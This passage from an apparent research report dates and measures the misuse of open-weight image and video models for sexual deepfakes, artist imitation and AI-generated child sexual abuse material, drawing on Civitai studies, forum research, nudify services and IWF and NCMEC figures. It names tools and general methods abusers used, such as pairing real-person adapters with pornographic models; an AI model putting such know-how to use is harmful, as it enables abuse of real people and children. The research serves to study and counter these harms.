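The date assigned to a harm depends on which of the five kinds of event is used to date it. All dates below are from 2022 unless the table gives another year.

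| Event | Sexual images of celebrities | Imitation of living artists | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | By 17 August, with leaked weights | Recorded in the week of release; possible in the beta test before 10 August | Probably imitation |
| Shared tool: base model | Leaked by 17 August, public on 22 August | The same | Neither |
| Shared tool: fine-tune | Models of singers by the start of November, with no sign that they were sexual | Model of Mengert's style around the end of October | Unclear |
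| First known victim | Between 17 and 24 August | Named artists in the week of release | Sexual images, by days at most |
| Steady volume | January 2023, for NSFW images of any kind | By 16 September, for one artist | Imitation |
| Recognition by platforms | Reddit's bans on 24 August | Bans on AI images by art communities, by 16 September | Sexual images |

The answer for demonstrations is inferred. Beta testers were making more than a million images a day with a model that responded readily to artists' names, and an earlier generator had already suggested Rutkowski's name. At least one tester very likely tried an artist's name before 17 August. A tester could conceivably have made a celebrity nude just as early, but there is less reason to assume so.

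The available counts don't show which kind of misuse reached a large volume first. Lexica made it easy to search for an artist's name, and a journalist did so within a month of the release. Nobody published a comparable count of sexual images of real people that autumn, and much of that activity may have taken place on private computers. Sexual misuse could therefore have reached a large volume as early as imitation of artists did.

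For recognition, the table uses the decisions of websites rather than those of police, regulators or legislatures. Reddit was able to act within two days of the release because it already had a rule against NCII. MIT Technology Review reported in mid-September that some art communities, including Newgrounds, had banned AI-generated images. These communities had to decide whether imitation and automation were acceptable at all. The three weeks between Reddit's action and the report may reflect which rules already existed more than which harm appeared first.

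These dates show that sexual images of celebrities were circulating almost as soon as people had the weights, before DreamBooth and Civitai. But they don't support calling sexual deepfakes the first misuse of Stable Diffusion, because imitation of artists probably began earlier, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material may have begun in the same weeks without anyone recording it.

Open weights also made more difference to the sexual images than to the imitations of artists' styles. People were already imitating Rutkowski on Midjourney, which kept its weights private. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people, although it had been available since April.

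## What do the records of hubs and forums show about sexual deepfakes?

Civitai began publicly hosting models of real people in November 2022, and four research teams have since studied its records. About 15% of the site's models depicted an identifiable person, nearly always a woman, and this share barely changed between late 2023 and early 2025. It is much harder to establish how many of these models people used to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because most of that use happens after the models are downloaded.

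### Four counts of one hub

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, 2024) collected the details of every model and image on Civitai up to 15 December 2023. The site had flagged 13,516 of the 87,042 models (15.5%) as depicting a real person.

The same paper also classes 23.5% of models as deepfakes based on their tags. The researchers took the 500 most common tags, had ChatGPT sort them into themes and corrected its mistakes by hand. They then counted every model with a tag from the "deepfakes" theme. Some of those tags, such as "celebrity" and "real person", suggest a real subject. Others, such as "model" and "realism", fit a photorealistic picture of an invented woman equally well, so the flag is the better measure. The two measures differ even more for images. By tags, 33% of images were deepfakes, but only 5.5% came from models with the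 real-person flag.

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged 2,083 of these to be deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the model pages they examined mentioned consent from the person depicted.

A year after Wei and colleagues, Wagner and Cetinic also counted Civitai's own flag, but only on adapters. Ghosh and colleagues studied demand, using the bounties people posted between October 2023 and January 2025.

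| Study | Records up to | What the researchers counted | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | 87,042 models | 13,516 flagged (15.5%) |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | 221,304 adapters | 33,804 flagged (15.3%) |
| Ghosh and colleagues | January 2025 | 4,847 bounties | 323 requests (6.7%) |

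The two largest counts of models depicting real people, 34,439 and 33,804, are close, although one comes from uploaders' tags and the other from the platform's flag. Many of the same models probably appear in both.

Real people made up a smaller share of bounties than of models, possibly because thousands of celebrity adapters were already free and few people needed to pay for one. Civitai also prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, though Ghosh and colleagues found that requests continued. Of the 323 requests, 289 were for women and 31 for men.

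### More NSFW images, but the same share of deepfake models

The number of flagged models grew by a factor of two and a half in the 13 months between the two counts, but the rest of the site grew just as fast. The two shares have slightly different denominators because Wei and colleagues included checkpoints, but even measured against all 231,252 models on the site in January 2025, the flagged adapters make up 14.6%. Deletions could still hide a change in the share of flagged models.

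Wagner and Cetinic analysed the ratings of 40.6 million images and found that the share rated above PG rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% by the end of December 2024.

Models of real people are unlikely to have caused most of that rise. By the end of 2023, they had produced 5.5% of the site's images, according to Wei and colleagues. Even if all of those images were NSFW, they could account for only a small part of the 39-percentage-point increase, unless people began using the models far more in 2024. The median flagged model had seven public images, compared with 16 for other models.

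The NSFW category is also broad. In a sample of about 40,000 images, Wagner and Cetinic found roughly six women for every man. Civitai had rated 85% of the images of women and 74% of the images of men above PG. Automatic classifiers wrongly label pictures of women as explicit more often than they do pictures of men, so the ratings may exaggerate how much of the content was sexual.

Most of the additional NSFW images therefore probably depict invented people and drawn characters. NCII may still have increased during those two years, but Civitai's public gallery can't show whether it did, because the site prohibited sexual images of real people and anyone who made them had a reason to keep them off it.

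### Flux and the jump in celebrity models

Hawkins and colleagues found that deepfake adapters made up 44.3% of new Flux adapters in December 2024, the highest share in any of the four studies. The share had risen steadily since Black Forest Labs released the model four months earlier.

That is about three times the share for Civitai as a whole, though the sampling could account for some of the difference. The researchers included only adapters with "Flux" in the name and at least 250 downloads. People who publish adapters of the same actress for several base models may be especially likely to put the base model in the name, which would make deepfakes seem more common than they were.

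But Hawkins and colleagues selected Stable Diffusion adapters on Civitai in the same way, and only 11% were deepfakes, compared with 35% for Flux over the whole period. Hugging Face had far fewer deepfakes, but the shares there also differed widely, with 0.3% for Stable Diffusion variants and 14.5% for Flux. The sampling method is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Upload dates may also explain part of the difference between Flux and Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion sample had accumulated since 2022, while every Flux adapter was new. If hobbyists were making more deepfakes by late 2024, Flux would look worse than Stable Diffusion even if people used the two in the same way. A fairer comparison would use only Stable Diffusion adapters from the same autumn, which the study doesn't report separately.

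Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and Hawkins and colleagues think the new model made deepfakes easier to produce. Black Forest Labs released Flux into a community that already had the tools, the photographs and an audience, none of which Stable Diffusion had in August 2022. Within four months, imitating real people had become one of the main uses of the new adapters.

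### What metadata can show about sexual use

Until May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people as long as the sample pictures weren't sexual, so uploaders had little reason to advertise a sexual purpose. The studies therefore find very different levels of sexual intent, depending on the clue they use:

- Among the "Celebrity" models, hardly any had the tag "nsfw", but Hawkins and colleagues found the tag "sexy" on 14.5%.
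- Among the deepfake models that they labelled by hand, about 12% also counted as sexual. In most of these cases the model depicted an adult performer, so the label reflected her profession and didn't show how anyone used the model.
- Among the bounties for real people, Ghosh and colleagues classified 24 of 323, or 7%, as NSFW.

The last figure looks surprisingly low, given that 48% of all bounties were NSFW. People who paid for deepfakes may mostly have wanted innocent pictures, or they may have kept quiet about what they wanted. They had reason to keep quiet, since the site displayed a notice on most of these requests that only work-safe images were allowed. A customer who receives a LoRA of an actress can use it for pornography without having mentioned that in the request.

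The method may also have missed some explicit requests. When a bounty included explicit pictures, the researchers gave the language model only the title and description, because it would not process the images. A request with a vague title and a sexual picture of a real woman could have been classified as general NSFW. Civitai was overlooking some explicit requests too, since the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 the researchers found.

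The images themselves provide more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues grouped images made with deepfake models by the occupation of the person shown. Civitai had labelled as NSFW about 10% of the images of entertainers and 14% of those of social media celebrities. The label is broad, but these images were public on a site whose rules prohibited showing real people in suggestive ways.

404 Media's 2023 investigation, *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, also describes clear cases of non-consensual sexual images on Civitai, on its Discord server and on other sites. People made them by combining a model of a real person with one of Civitai's many pornographic models. Civitai's records therefore show that some of its users made such images, but not how many did or how often.

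Counts of deepfake models also omit tools that are not made to depict a specific person. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data, whose name referred to undressing people, had 363,060 downloads, more than 800 times the average for a "Celebrity" model. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the NSFW images on Civitai came from models that the site had not labelled NSFW, so a model's label does not reliably show what people make with it.

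Download totals have a similar problem, because one person can download hundreds of adapters and never use most of them, while another can make thousands of images with a single file. The 14.9 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted show wide interest in models of celebrities, but nobody can work out from them how many abusive images or victims there were.

### From celebrities to influencers

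The usual account lists the victims as celebrities first, then influencers, then private people. Hub records support this order as a ranking by volume. In Wei and colleagues' data from late 2023, 3,916 models depicted actresses and 441 depicted internet influencers or streamers. These counts do not match the paper's summary, which calls social media celebrities the most common victims.

A year later, Hawkins and colleagues looked at the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models. Forty-six were of film and television performers, 25 of musicians, 14 of adult performers and 13 of internet personalities. In the full collection, 1,165 models had a tag referring to Instagram and 504 had one referring to YouTube. Some of these people were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers.

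None of this shows when abusers first targeted influencers. 404 Media had already listed influencers, YouTubers and athletes alongside celebrities in 2023, so both celebrities and influencers were targets within about a year of Stable Diffusion's release. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at Berkeley, told 404 Media that the threat had spread to "anyone with even a modest digital footprint".

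These studies almost entirely miss private people. To learn whom the flagged adapters depicted, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify them. They kept a person only if at least two of the models agreed on the name and country. This left 8,243 people, with actors the largest group among both women and men. The language models would have labelled someone's former girlfriend "unknown", which would have excluded her, so the list couldn't have shown a shift towards private victims even if one had occurred.

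### Private victims on forums

Forums are more useful than hubs for finding private victims because forum users request deepfakes of specific people. Two recent studies of one anonymous site have completely different findings about who those people are.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* covered a board for sexual requests over 41 days in early 2026 and found that about three quarters of the 16,876 requests it identified were for people who weren't celebrities. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *It Takes a Forum*, which studied a long-running discussion on another board between June and November 2025. They labelled 6,098 posts as requests involving celebrities and only 190 as requests involving private people.

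People on the first board typically uploaded a photograph and asked someone else to alter it. Many on the second board were making pictures themselves and wanted adapters, which are easier to train when the person depicted has many photographs online. Medeiros and colleagues found 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities on the second board.

The methods probably widened the gap. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text, not images, so if a user posted a coworker's photograph with a few words, they could not tell who she was. At least 11,400 of the 17,702 requests for pictures have neither label, and many of those could concern private people.

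The other study may instead have overcounted private people. It used a language model to check each picture and treated anyone the model didn't recognise as a non-celebrity, so an obscure actress could count as private. The method was 88% accurate in a test on 100 images.

The mix of victims varies so much between two boards of one site that comparing different sites in different years can't show when the mix changed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* bases its reported large rise in non-celebrity victims on such a comparison, and its baseline includes a marketplace that officially allowed only celebrities.

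Han, Li and colleagues found in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2025) that the site did little to enforce that rule. The rule may still have discouraged people from openly posting deepfakes of private people, so it remains a plausible reason for the low baseline. Han and colleagues also list power over an intimate partner among the motives for making sexual deepfakes, and most intimate partners are private people.

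Hawkins and colleagues cite ActiveFence's estimates that, between 2022 and 2023, threads about making NCII of private people increased fivefold while the number of sexual deepfake images rose by 87%. This suggests that interest in private victims grew faster than the practice as a whole. But one estimate counts threads and the other counts images, and a single thread can lead to hundreds of images or none.

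### Services that need one photograph

Commercial "nudify" services offer to undress whoever appears in a customer's photograph, rather than a fixed catalogue of celebrities. A picture from a private social media account works as well as a film still. Private women were possible victims three years before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. In June 2019, an app for undressing women in photographs attracted so much criticism that its makers shut it down within days.

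By August 2024, nudification was an established business. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) studied 20 nudification websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. Customers only had to upload a photograph and click, and prices started at six cents an image. The researchers add in an article for USENIX that most of the sites paid commissions of up to 50% to people who brought in customers. Some also let outsiders build their own nudify sites on the same system.

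Traffic to nudify sites was still growing in October 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits that month, and that one of them had more than twice its average from the previous winter and spring. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 nudify apps in six Reddit communities for sexual AI content. Visits and links don't show how many pictures people made or which models the sites ran, so only part of this harm may come from open weights.

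School cases provide the best evidence of when sexual deepfakes began to harm private people. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported that students used nudify tools to make sexual images of classmates, according to figures cited by Medeiros and colleagues. There are at least 600 known victims, more than 60 of them in one North American case. The first documented harm to private people therefore came within about a year of Stable Diffusion's release, and there may have been earlier cases that nobody reported.

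The surveys that Hawkins and colleagues cite are less helpful for dating the harm, because they don't show when the images were made. In one, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In another, 13% of British teenagers had encountered a nude deepfake. A whole school can hear about one case, so these percentages are much higher than the share of students who were victims. The British figures came out in 2024, so they are consistent with the school cases but don't date the harm any earlier.

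### Why private victims seem to come last

The sequence partly reflects the limits of the tools. Text prompts could produce likenesses only of famous people, and an adapter needed about 20 photographs of a person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* finds signs of this in the pictures from early 2026. A detection program attributed 36% of the synthetic sexual scenes of celebrities to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model with many celebrity adapters, but only 18% of those of other people. Someone who wants to abuse a colleague is more likely to use a tool that needs only one photograph. Video generators can also work from one picture, and private people appeared in 60% of the videos on the board, compared with 53% of the images.

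Deepfakes of private people are also harder to notice. On the same board, the 50 most popular celebrities accounted for 38% of all celebrity content, and pictures of one star appeared in 38 threads. Pictures of private people rarely left the thread where they were first posted. The victim may never find out, and journalists have no famous name to report. The gap between onset and first observation is therefore probably longer for private people than for celebrities.

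Some abusers want the victim to know about the sexual deepfakes they make. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, examined requests for such images and found that public humiliation was a common motive. It concludes that control and power matter more to the people involved than sexual gratification. These motives fit with abusers targeting people they know, and such cases are more likely to reach a school or the police than pictures kept private.

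The evidence suggests that celebrities dominated the public record in 2022, influencers joined them by 2023, and cases involving private people became widely known that same year. Abusers may have targeted private people before 2023, since they could already alter single photographs with Stable Diffusion in the autumn of 2022, and nobody could count how many did.

### A few people supply much of the material

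Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models. One user had uploaded 975 of them. Half of the users had uploaded only one model each, and the other half had uploaded 96% of the total.

A prolific uploader who arrives, leaves or changes base model can alter a monthly total even if public interest stays the same. For example, 975 uploads would equal about 40% of the almost 2,400 new models in December 2024.

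Money can't have been the main reason for most of this work. Users had tipped the creators of all these models about 1.5 million Buzz in total, worth roughly $1,500, or four cents a model. Some creators may have earned more elsewhere, and popularity was also a reward. Wei and colleagues found that creators who shared deepfake models tended to have more followers than those who shared neither deepfake nor NSFW models.

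Demand was less concentrated. Ghosh and colleagues found that the most active fifth of people requesting deepfakes posted 56% of the deepfake bounties, close to the 53% for bounties without NSFW content.

On the forum board in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 61 users with recognisable names posted 21% of the sexual images and videos, and the busiest of them posted 780. Because 91% of all posts were anonymous, it is unknown how much of the material came from a few people. The same 61 users may also have posted anonymously, or hundreds of others may have posted one picture each.

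These users also influenced others' requests, which rose when the busiest of them opened a new thread. Six of the ten most active set rules about whose pictures they would alter. One accepted only private people, not celebrities, and others wanted to know the woman's name and her relationship to the person asking. A handful of suppliers could therefore shift the board's mix of victims, which is another reason to treat its high share of private people with caution.

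Few requests succeeded. The study used face matching and found a response to 23% of requests. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies containing a picture or file, and found them for 0.4% of the picture requests on the board they studied. The true rate there must be higher, because people also post results without replying to the request. Still, both studies suggest that many more people wanted such images than could make them.

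Some of those people learned to make their own. Medeiros and colleagues followed 172 named users who posted generated pictures, 71 of whom had started in another role, usually by joining the conversation. Of these, 40 had exchanged messages with someone who taught others before they posted their first picture. Those 40 may have been the most determined users and might have learned without help, so the figures don't prove that they learned because of the teaching.

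People can now also buy sexual AI services from freelancers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers on Fiverr, a general freelancing site, including some to train custom sexual LoRAs. Three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. More than half of the offers mentioned OnlyFans, where performers sell their own sexual content, so some customers may have wanted pictures of themselves or an invented persona. But 83% advertised features that would also work on a photograph of somebody else.

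## When did AI-generated child sexual abuse material appear?

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, first saw AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in spring 2023, seven to nine months after Stable Diffusion's release. Offenders had probably been making it since autumn 2022. It spread on hidden forums during 2023, and realistic video followed in 2025.

### The first signs

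The earliest published evidence of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is the report that Thiel and colleagues released on 24 June 2023. They found that offenders had adopted the same openly shared models and techniques that hobbyists were improving for adult pornography. The report also contains the best evidence that this material appeared early, because Thorn measured a rise in it in offender communities since August 2022.

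Thorn's study was internal, so outsiders can't check how many files the trend is based on. The share was still below 1% in mid-2023, so the figures for the first months may reflect very few files. The study also counted only photorealistic files, so it would have missed cruder attempts from the autumn of 2022.

Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, writes that child-safety researchers began detecting highly realistic material in early 2023. The chief executive of the IWF gave a similar date but described the pictures from that spring as clumsy, with body parts missing or out of proportion, and said that half a year later trained analysts had real difficulty telling the best ones from photographs. The researchers and the hotline may have seen different samples.

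Offenders' discussion of AI grew fastest in 2023. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* counts 9,204 posts about AI on ten dark-web forums that year, seven times as many as on the same number of forums in 2022. The increase in 2024 was about 70%. Several long-standing forums also opened sections for AI in 2023, according to the IWF.

The yearly totals may understate how active forum members were in late 2022. If nearly all of that year's 1,325 posts came after the August release, members were already writing about 300 a month, compared with about 770 a month in 2023.

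*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) traces offenders' misuse of AI to face-swapping tools, which came before the open image models of 2021 and 2022. It calls those models a "significant step-change" because people without technical expertise could use them too.

### One forum, counted twice

The IWF first measured the volume on a single dark-web forum, where members posted 20,254 AI-generated images in September 2023. Analysts set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, and assessed the other 11,108. They judged 2,978 criminal under British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough to count as "pseudo-photographs", and 416 were non-photographic images such as drawings.

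About 15% of all the images posted were criminal. More than half of the images that analysts assessed and judged not to be criminal showed children but no sexual activity.

The criminal pseudo-photographs were about as severe as other abuse material. The IWF placed 22% of them in Category A, the most serious class in British law, compared with 20% of the material it had dealt with in 2022. Almost all of the pseudo-photographs showed girls.

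IWF returned to the same forum in March and April 2024. IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024) reports that analysts assessed more than 12,000 new images from one month and confirmed over 3,500 as criminal, about 18% more than in September. A change of that size could result from one of the forum's few regular contributors joining or leaving. The number of images in Category A, the most severe, rose much more sharply, from 564 to more than 955.

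By then the material was also appearing on the ordinary web. In the year to March 2024, the IWF assessed 375 reports of AI-generated content and found criminal images in 70 of them. Almost all of these reports concerned sites that anyone can visit without special software.

Offenders shared models as well as pictures. In 2023, IWF found just over 100 posts on one forum that claimed to offer models made to generate this material. By the 2024 update, a single offender had shared links to models of 128 named victims. In December 2025, IWF found 202 models on one forum. These figures count different things (posts, victims and models), so they don't give a growth rate, but they show that offenders had a supply of such models from 2023 onwards.

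### Video in 2025

The forum had no AI-generated videos when IWF studied it in autumn 2023. In spring 2024 analysts found nine there. Offenders had made them by putting a child's face onto adult pornography or recordings of real abuse. The analysts also found a fully synthetic 18-second video on the open web, but it flickered too much to pass for real.

The large increase came about a year later. The Christian Institute's *AI-made videos of child sex abuse rocket online* (2025) reports that IWF found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the first half of 2024. IWF counted 13 in all of 2024 and 3,443 in all of 2025. Since 11 of the 2024 videos were from the second half of the year, the increase began around the start of 2025. About 65% of the 2025 videos were in Category A, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

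IWF has published two percentages for this rise. Its January press release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), gives 3,440 videos, an increase of 26,362%. The full report in March gives 3,443 videos, an increase of 26,385%. The percentages differ because the baseline was only 13 videos, so each of the three additional videos adds almost eight percentage points.

The 2024 baseline is doubtful. IWF found nine videos on one forum in March and April 2024, but its later figures include only two from the first half of that year. At least seven are missing, perhaps because IWF kept the forum study separate from its routine work. Adding seven to the 2024 total would reduce the rise from about 265-fold to about 170-fold. Either way, a form of abuse that analysts rarely saw in 2024 was common in 2025.

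IWF appears to have found more videos but fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than the year before. If both years were counted the same way, IWF found about 7,000 still images in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, a fall of about a third. Offenders may have moved from pictures to video, or analysts may have spent more time on video.

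The number of still images rose again in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives IWF's count as 6,310 for the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 for all of 2025. These figures seem to cover only still images, because 4,512 is close to the 2025 total without videos. The 2025 count was unusually low, but the monthly rate has still risen by about 80% since 2024.

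All these counts depend on analysts recognising synthetic images. Analysts used to look for an overly polished appearance, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says this sign stopped being reliable in 2025. As the material becomes more realistic, analysts may record more of it as real photographs.

Reports from offenders and victims have risen along with the hotline's counts. Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour towards children, told IWF that the number of callers who described using AI to view or create sexual images of children had doubled in a year. Report Remove, a service that children in Britain can ask to block sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images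 involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been edited without AI.

Such cases also overlap with sexual deepfakes. A fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate is a deepfake and, under British law, potentially CSAM, so the school cases that came to light from 2023 are part of the history of both harms. In a Thorn survey cited in *Position*, one in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

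### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that known abuse images were present in LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion web pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* puts the number in the hundreds. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) gives more than 1,000 verified instances, or roughly one picture in five million.

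The discovery shows that the model's developers had used records of real children's abuse before any user had access to the model. The problem went unnoticed for 16 months after Stable Diffusion's release, even though the index was public.

The discovery doesn't show that these images gave the model its ability to produce CSAM. Earlier work had assumed that models can combine what they learn separately about children and about sexual acts, according to a passage from Thiel's report quoted in The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*. If so, a model trained on a cleaned dataset could still produce such material as long as the dataset contained both subjects. The abuse images may have made the results more realistic, but finding them in the index can't show by how much.

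The LAION-5B training data also can't explain why the first sightings came when they did, because it didn't change between the release and spring 2023. This doesn't apply to offenders' own models, which they made after the release from material they chose themselves.

### What the CyberTipline totals include

American figures seem to show much faster growth than IWF's. The child-protection centre NCMEC takes reports from companies and the public through its CyberTipline, and began tracking those connected with generative AI in January 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, the latest full year.

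None of these totals is a count of AI-generated CSAM. A company marks a report by ticking a box labelled "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that companies mean different things by it. They may have found a newly generated image, a written request for one, a user's upload of a known abuse image, or such an image in their own training data. NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 shows how much this matters:

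| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users attempting to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
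| CSAM that companies found in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

The row that most clearly describes AI-generated CSAM makes up about 0.5% of the total. Other rows may contain some too, especially the reports with too little information. The categories add up to about 70,000 less than the 1.5 million total.

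Amazon and OpenAI sent 94% of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, with 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon has said that none of its reports were of AI-generated material. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson saying that the company deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" for its scan, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

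The 2024 total may be inflated in the same way. Amazon's AI division sent the CyberTipline 30,759 reports that year. If all of them carried the AI mark, which is uncertain, they would account for 46% of the 67,000. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret because NCMEC gave companies no way to flag individual files as AI-generated until October 2023.

Labels applied by NCMEC's own staff are a better measure. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had labelled just over 11,000. The staff total combines all three years, so it doesn't show when the number rose, and it is small beside the 61.8 million files of all kinds that NCMEC received in 2025 alone. NCMEC also counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender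 was someone in the child's life.

The CyberTipline is a particularly poor guide to the misuse of open-weight models, because material an offender generates at home reaches it only if the offender later shares it and a company or a member of the public notices.

### A late start or late detection?

Sexual deepfakes of adults entered the public record before AI-generated CSAM did. Reddit banned communities for NSFW images two days after Stable Diffusion's release, whereas no hotline confirmed AI-generated CSAM until 2023. The gap could mean that offenders began making CSAM with AI later, or that they began at about the same time and hid it.

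Several facts suggest a later start. The forums organised around AI only in 2023, and the images IWF saw that spring were crude, as one would expect if the practice were new. Many offenders may also have had little interest at first. IWF found that some forum members considered AI images inferior to recordings of real abuse, and thought the great majority of such communities might share this view.

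But IWF and NCMEC could hardly have recorded a case in 2022, because neither began looking for AI material until early 2023. Thorn's study is the only one of these sources that measured the material itself back to 2022, and it shows the rise starting in the month Stable Diffusion was released. The guide that circulated on the forums in early 2023 also suggests earlier activity, since its writer must have experimented before giving advice. And offenders had far more reason to hide than the people who posted celebrity nudes on Reddit, because their acts were a serious crime in many countries.

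Some offenders therefore probably made AI-generated CSAM in the autumn of 2022, at about the same time as the first sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion. The case for a later date is stronger if the question is when the material became common. It made up less than 1% of the files in Thorn's sample in mid-2023, and by October the IWF had confirmed it in only 15 of the reports it received. At the end of that year, Civitai alone hosted more than 13,000 models of real people.

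Even this comparison is between a public website and activity that offenders hide. IPPPRI, a British policing research institute, wrote in 2024 that very little was known about how far offenders share what they make. A dated file on a seized computer could prove that someone was making this material in September 2022, but not how many others were.

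## Did the same misuse come first with later kinds of model?

Open video models repeated part of the 2022 pattern. Hobbyists were sharing pornography made with Alibaba's Wan 2.1 about a day after its release in February 2025. Voice cloning is the strongest possible counterexample, because imitation of singers was documented by May 2023 and sexual misuse only by July 2025. People who downloaded language models also used them for sexual role-play early on, but this use need not have a victim, because a chatbot can play an invented character.

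Later releases are not independent tests of the pattern. Like Flux, the open video models reached hobbyists who already had tools and an audience and could switch to the new model. If the same people do the same thing with each release, that is weaker evidence for a general rule than if separate communities had each done it on their own.

### Pornography within a day of Wan 2.1

*HunyuanVideo* (Kong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presented Tencent's open-weight video generator on 3 December 2024. The earliest dated sign of its misuse is from 26 February 2025, when a member of a Telegram channel for non-consensual AI pornography mentioned it in a message. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* quotes the message and adds that HunyuanVideo was popular in that community. The misuse therefore began within 85 days of the release, and probably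 much sooner, since the model must have taken some time to become popular. CyberMaterial (2025), summarising a press investigation from March, reports that people had modified HunyuanVideo to make pornography of real people.

Non-sexual imitation also appeared early. Creative Bloq's *Viral video of Keanu Reeves in Severance* describes a demonstration in which a HunyuanVideo user put the actor's face over existing footage from a television series. The article calls the model new, but the clip has no firm date, so it could have come before or after the first sexual use.

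The record is much more precise for Wan 2.1, which Alibaba released on 25 February 2025. Within about 24 hours, hobbyists had shared dozens of short pornographic clips made with it, and at least two versions modified for pornography were on Civitai. Each had hundreds of downloads by the time 404 Media reported on them. The title of one also mentioned HunyuanVideo, so its maker had probably done similar work for that older model.

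The evidence for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is weaker. The day after the release, the Telegram user praised Wan 2.1 and posted a sample clip in a community that made sexual media of real people. The clip came from Civitai, and nothing in the article suggests that it showed a real person. A shared tool for making sexual videos therefore existed within a day, and people who made NCII knew about it, but it is unclear when someone first used it to make NCII.

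Sexual fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion were only beginning to appear in early November 2022, about ten weeks after its release, while those of Wan 2.1 took a day. Greater demand could explain the difference, but so could two other things. Stable Diffusion could already produce nudity without fine-tuning, so its users had less need for a sexual fine-tune. And by 2025 a reporter was following these communities closely enough to notice a new adapter within hours, which nobody is known to have done in 2022.

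404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that people made most non-consensual videos at that time with mainstream commercial services rather than open-weight models. The commercial services needed only a photograph and a written description, while the free, modified models took more skill. The investigation gives no counts, but it suggests that weak safeguards on a company's own service can matter as much as the release of weights.

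These tools could animate a single photograph, so abusers didn't have to start with celebrities, as they mostly had with Stable Diffusion. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, the first AI videos that analysts saw were face swaps, so abusers of children also had methods that didn't depend on the new open video models.

### Which video models people use for NSFW content

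News reports cover the models that people misuse, so they can't show how many releases attract little sexual use. Kamachee and colleagues instead chose models by popularity, searching Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They grouped these models into ten families, each including all of one developer's versions and everything that other people derived from them.

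They then looked for places where they could count each family's use. They examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most offered no usable counts. They settled on six Reddit communities with over 100,000 members each (three of them NSFW), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

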